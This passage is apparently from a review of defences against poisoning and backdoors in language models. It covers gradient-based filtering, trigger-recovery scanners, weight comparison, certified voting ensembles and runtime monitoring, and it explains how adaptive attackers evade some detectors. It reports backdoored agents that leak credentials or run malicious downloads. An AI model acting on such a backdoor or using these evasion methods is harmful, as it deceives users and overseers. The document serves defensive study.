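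Even rare-word triggers often survived ONION. It cut their success rate from 85% to 6% on one set of questions, but the rate stayed above 91% on the other three. ONION's deletions also damaged ordinary questions. On the set where it worked best, the share of correct answers fell from 39% to 26%.

### Looking at gradients

The defence that Zhao and colleagues propose ignores how a text reads and examines how it would change the model. For each training example, GradSentry computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's last layer, which turns internal representations into scores for each token. This gradient is a large table of numbers. A standard calculation called singular value decomposition splits it into separate directions of change, each with a strength σ. GradSentry takes the 16 strongest directions, divides each strength by their total to get shares p₁ to p₁₆, and computes

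$$H=-\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16}p_j\log p_j$$

The score H is near 0 if one direction dominates and 1 if all are equally strong. With four directions instead of 16, for example, shares of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 would give 0.42. Zhao and colleagues argue that a clean example mostly reinforces what the model already does, while a poisoned one must also link the trigger to the attacker's output, which spreads the change over more directions. GradSentry plots the scores of all the examples, looks for two peaks, and discards every example scoring above the valley between them. If it doesn't find two clear peaks, it uses a fixed cut-off of 0.7.

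In the main tests, 10% of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned. GradSentry found every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of data set and attack, and the models trained on the remaining data never showed the target behaviour. It also found every poisoned example at every poison rate tested, from 1% to 90%.

False alarms varied much more. On data with no poison, GradSentry wrongly discarded 0.06% of the examples in two of the data sets, 0.6% in the third and 10.6% in the fourth, WebQA. An earlier method, which groups similar gradients into clusters, discarded almost half of the clean WebQA data. Clustering can split a data set in two even when there is nothing to separate.

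Zhao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows how GradSentry works. This attacker added ordinary instructions to each poisoned question and put the first 50% or 70% of the correct answer before the malicious text, to make the gradient look more like a clean one. GradSentry still found all the poison in all eight tests.

But that attacker had to keep the original target output, and every attack in the paper used the same one, an invitation to click on a malicious link. This may have made detection easier. The gradient of the last layer is a sum of single-direction terms, one for each token the model learns to predict, so it can't have more independent directions than there are tokens. If the loss covers only the answer, a three-token answer can score at most log 3/log 16, or 0.40, while adding 12 tokens raises the limit to 0.98. GradSentry could therefore be partly detecting the length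 of the poisoned answers. Poison that replaces one short answer with another would be a harder test.

GradSentry has been shown to work only on fine-tuning data, and Zhao and colleagues leave pretraining to future work. The variety of pretraining text may be a greater obstacle than computing time. A question-answering data set contains one kind of text, but a pretraining corpus mixes poems, tables, program code and much else, and clean documents may differ from each other more than they differ from poisoned ones. With a 7-billion-parameter model, GradSentry takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, so 100 million equally short examples would take between 560 and 1,400 hours on one processor.

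### Recovering an unknown trigger from a trained model

People who download a model usually can't inspect its training data, but they can look for a backdoor in the model itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor scanner built at Microsoft. It needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour.

The scanner relies on models memorising poisoned training examples. It prompts the model with only the marker that opens a user's turn and generates text with 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often output whole poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects the strings that recur in these outputs and tests each one by placing it in front of ordinary prompts. A real trigger changes the model's output sharply and makes it more predictable. The model also processes the trigger almost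 separately from the rest of the prompt, which shows in its attention weights, the numbers that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In one small model, a single token of a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters, without a false alarm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that the method may miss triggers that vary or depend on context. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) gives an example, a backdoor triggered by an obsessive tone about a series of novels. Only one of 512 freely generated texts had anything to do with that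 trigger, but the experiment tested free sampling, not the complete scanner.

Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the model learned its backdoor in supervised fine-tuning. If the backdoor came instead from a few hundred web pages in a pretraining corpus, those pages needn't contain the marker that the scanner uses as its prompt, and the model would have gone through a great deal of other training since.

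Khilar's own method, from November 2026, never runs the suspect model. It compares the model's parameters with those of the base model from which somebody fine-tuned it. If ΔW is the change in one of the early layers and x_k is the base model's internal representation of token k at that layer, then the length of ΔW·x_k measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the layer's response to that token. Some tokens score highly in every fine-tuned model, so Khilar also computes the scores for clean fine-tuned models and uses their average μ_k and standard deviation s_k:

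$$z_k=\frac{\lVert \Delta W\,x_k\rVert-\mu_k}{s_k}$$

Suppose one token scores 20 in the suspect model, and its scores in clean models average 19 with a standard deviation of 2. Its z-value is 0.5. Another token scores 5, and its scores in clean models average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its z-value is 6, so it is the suspicious one despite its lower raw score.

Excluding punctuation and very short fragments, the token with the highest z-value was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. The two models had only about 350 million parameters each, and the trigger was in 12.5% of the fine-tuning examples. Attackers who knew the method could defeat it. When Khilar added the trigger's score to the training loss as a penalty, the method failed on all eight models, while the backdoor worked every time and ordinary accuracy didn't change. Leaving the first 13 layers untrained and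 then filling them with random noise of a plausible size worked equally well.

Some poison has no trigger to recover, because it affects every request for a certain kind of task. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) look for this kind of poison by comparing the outputs of a fine-tuned model and its base model on 141 tasks. They pick the three tasks on which the two models' next-token probabilities differ most, then search for words or phrases that appear in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and in none of the base model's. They tested the method on 216 poisoned models and report few false alarms on clean ones. The method works only if the auditor's list includes the poisoned task, and an attacker can stay below the 60% threshold by affecting fewer answers.

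Defenders can also disrupt a backdoor without knowing its trigger. In *BackFlush*, Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) train a suspect model on extra harmless data and then make it unlearn that data, which also disrupts existing backdoors. They report an attack success rate of about 1% afterwards. They call the method knowledge-free, but they compare the suspect model with a clean one to decide whether it needs treatment.

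The methods of Khilar, Sun et al., and Rachapudi et al. all need a clean model for comparison. If the pretraining data was poisoned, the base model already contains the backdoor, so subtracting its parameters or discounting its outputs could hide the backdoor from the auditor.

Broader tests are also discouraging. The benchmark *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* includes a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some techniques detected that a model was poisoned, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. Searches tended to find jailbreaks instead, which are prompts that get past a model's safety training without any backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues made the task easier by assuming that the defender knows the harmful action and only has to find the situation that triggers it. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

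### Voting among models trained on separate data

Certified defences limit the effect of poison without having to find it. The developer divides the training examples into separate parts, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on every answer. Each poisoned example is in only one part, so it can corrupt only one model. The proof makes the worst-case assumption that one poisoned example gives the attacker complete control of that model.

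Suppose seven models vote on the next word, and five choose "open" and two choose "closed". One poisoned example can change the result to 4–3, and "open" still wins. Two can change it to 3–4. In general, the winner is safe against k poisoned examples if

$$V_1-V_2\ge 2k+1$$

where V₁ and V₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up. The factor of two is there because a corrupted voter takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other.

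For a longer answer, the models vote on the first word, add the winner to the text, and vote again. Each guarantee depends on the earlier words staying the same, so an answer is only as safe as its closest vote so far:

| Word | Vote | Poisoned examples this vote withstands | Poisoned examples the answer so far withstands |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7–0 | 3 | 3 |
| Second | 6–1 | 2 | 2 |
| Third | 4–3 | 0 | 0 |
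| Fourth | 7–0 | 3 | 0 |

The unanimous fourth vote can't restore the guarantee. If each word independently had a 95% chance of a safe margin, the chance that every word had one would be 36% for 20 words and 0.6% for 100.

A guarantee against one particular harmful word can be stronger than a guarantee against any change to the winning word. If the vote is four for "open", three for "closed" and none for the harmful word, one poisoned example can make "closed" win. The attacker needs three to make the harmful word win, by taking two votes from "open" and one from "closed". In February 2026, Ghitu and Wicker published an algorithm that computes the minimum number of poisoned examples needed to make a particular word win any given vote.

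They first applied it to an agent that chooses among 150 software tools. They divided 50,000 fine-tuning examples into 500 parts and trained a copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each. For the median request, an attacker would have to alter at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent choose a different valid tool. That is almost the highest figure possible when 500 models vote. The ensemble chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. The guarantee also applies to wrong choices, because it covers only whether poison can change a choice.

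Running 500 models one after another on a single processor raised the response time from 0.3 seconds to 150 seconds. Running them in parallel on enough processors would bring it back down, but the hardware would cost correspondingly more. Training only the last three layers of each model, so that the models can share the rest of the computation, made the system almost six times faster. But accuracy fell to 54%, and the median guarantee fell to 163 examples.

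Longer answers were much harder to protect. Ghitu and Wicker divided a set of human preferences between answers into 20 parts and trained three small language models on them. With 20 voters, no guarantee can cover more than nine altered examples. The ranges in the table are for the three models, and the run-off is a more elaborate vote in which the two leading tokens compete again:

| Altered examples | Answers whose first token is safe, simple vote | Tokens guaranteed unchanged, simple vote | Tokens guaranteed unchanged, run-off | Tokens before a harmful answer becomes possible |
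|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86–95% | 5.8–6.3 | 8.0–8.3 | 20.5–25.4 |
| 5 | 45–70% | 1.3–2.1 | 3.2–4.5 | 18.5–21.8 |
| 9 | 10–46% | 0.3–0.5 | 0.8–1.3 | 8.2–9.2 |

Even if only one example is altered, the output is guaranteed to stay the same for only about eight tokens, which is shorter than a typical sentence. Having the models vote on whole phrases would save time, but they might word their phrases slightly differently, which would split the vote.

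Voting also helped when there was far more poison than the proof covers. When the researchers poisoned 10% of the preference data, the attack succeeded in up to 49% of cases against a single model but in less than 6% against the ensemble.

These experiments cover only post-training, and applying the method to pretraining would be expensive. Dividing Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens among 500 models would leave each with about 12 billion, as much as the smallest model in the experiments by Souly and colleagues was trained on. Using 20 models would be more practical. The proof would then guarantee nothing against 250 poisoned documents, because they could reach every model. But each model would train on only 12 or 13 of them on average, and Souly and colleagues found that even 100 were too few to plant a backdoor. The method might therefore protect much better than the proof guarantees, unless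 the attacker posted 20 times as many documents.

### Why rare poison is hard to identify

Suppose a corpus of 100 million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and a filter catches 99% of poison while wrongly flagging 1% of clean documents. It removes 247 or 248 poisoned documents and leaves two or three. It also removes

$$0.01\times 99{,}999{,}750\approx 1{,}000{,}000$$

clean ones. Only about one flagged document in 4,000 is poisoned.

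This filter would be excellent at preventing a simple backdoor, because the two or three poisoned documents left would probably be far too few to plant one. Developers routinely discard much more than 1% of what they crawl, though the loss matters more if the false alarms are concentrated in one dialect or subject.

The filter would be nearly useless for discovering an attack. It flags about 1,000,000 documents if the corpus is clean and about 1,000,250 if the corpus is poisoned, a difference too small to notice. Checking the flagged documents by hand, at a minute each, would take one person about eight years of full-time work. For even half of the flagged documents to be poison, the filter could wrongly flag at most about one clean document in 400,000.

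No filter described above comes close to that. The next table applies their measured error rates to the same corpus, although the rates come from small data sets and could be quite different on web pages:

| Filter | Poison found | Clean data flagged | Poison left, out of 250 | Clean documents discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity ranking, Wallace and colleagues | 36% | 9% | 160 | 9 million |
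| Distance from misclassified examples, Wallace and colleagues | 84% | 22% | 40 | 22 million |
| GradSentry, best data sets | 100% | 0.06% | 0 | 60,000 |
| GradSentry, WebQA | 100% | 10.6% | 0 | 10.6 million |

An attacker can also respond to a filter by adding more poison. If the filter catches 99% of poisoned documents, the attacker would need 25,000 to get 250 through. With web comments that each have a 0.13% chance of inclusion, the attacker would have to try about 19 million pages, compared with 190,000 without the filter. But the 99% rate applies only to poison similar to what the filter was tested on.

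### Rules about sources

Judging documents by their origin avoids some of these difficulties, because an attacker can rewrite a text more easily than change where it appears. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* proposes three such rules without testing them. A developer could remove visitors' comments when converting pages to text, or filter them separately from the main article. It could give less weight to pages that let anyone post without an account. It could also compare copies of a page from successive crawls and treat newly added comments as riskier.

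Removing comments is the simplest of the three and would stop almost all poisoning by that route, wherever the software recognises them. Few crawled pages have comments, so the loss of text would be modest, though some of it would be useful discussion. Comparing copies of a page from different crawls is less reliable, because legitimate comments also appear between crawls, and a malicious comment already present at the first crawl would not look new.

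None of these rules stops attackers who publish on their own sites or buy expired domains. A list of trusted sources would stop them, but any list based on web addresses is weakened when text gets copied from one site to another, as Waight and colleagues found with state-coordinated articles. Records of where each document came from are still useful after an attack, because a developer who finds one poisoned page can look up everything else from the same source. This is easier than searching for similar wording.

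Rewriting the corpus with a language model works regardless of the source and removes most rare triggers, but it leaves about two-thirds of planted brand claims in place. Combining it with perplexity filters therefore helps less than one might hope, because both methods work best against strange text and worst against fluent opinions.

### Checks on what a deployed model does

A backdoored agent has to act before it can do damage, so a monitor can check its actions without knowing the poison or the trigger. If the agent tries to download a program from an unfamiliar server and run it, the monitor can block the command or ask a person to approve it. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) cites an experiment in which monitoring tool calls could catch agents that had learned to start leaking passwords and other credentials in a chosen year.

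Monitoring also has a base-rate problem. Hu and colleagues' most effective backdoor responded to requests to set up software, which often require a download anyway. Blocking every download would make the agent much less useful, but a monitor that allows some must distinguish the attacker's server from legitimate ones. A list of approved servers is a practical compromise for a company whose agents need only a few.

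Developers can also monitor a model's internal activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes simple classifiers that use a model's internal representations to detect when a backdoored model is about to misbehave. In controlled tests, they ranked a bad case above a normal one more than 99% of the time. They work without information about the trigger, but they might fail on another family of models or against an attacker who trained the backdoor to evade them.

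For code-completion models, the equivalent check is to scan the suggested code. Disguised poison like that of Rubel and colleagues can get past a scanner in the training data, but a successful attack has to put the insecure code into the programmer's file, where the same scanner can look for it. Checking answers one at a time doesn't reveal a planted preference for one brand, because each answer may be a reasonable opinion and the bias appears only when somebody compares many of them.
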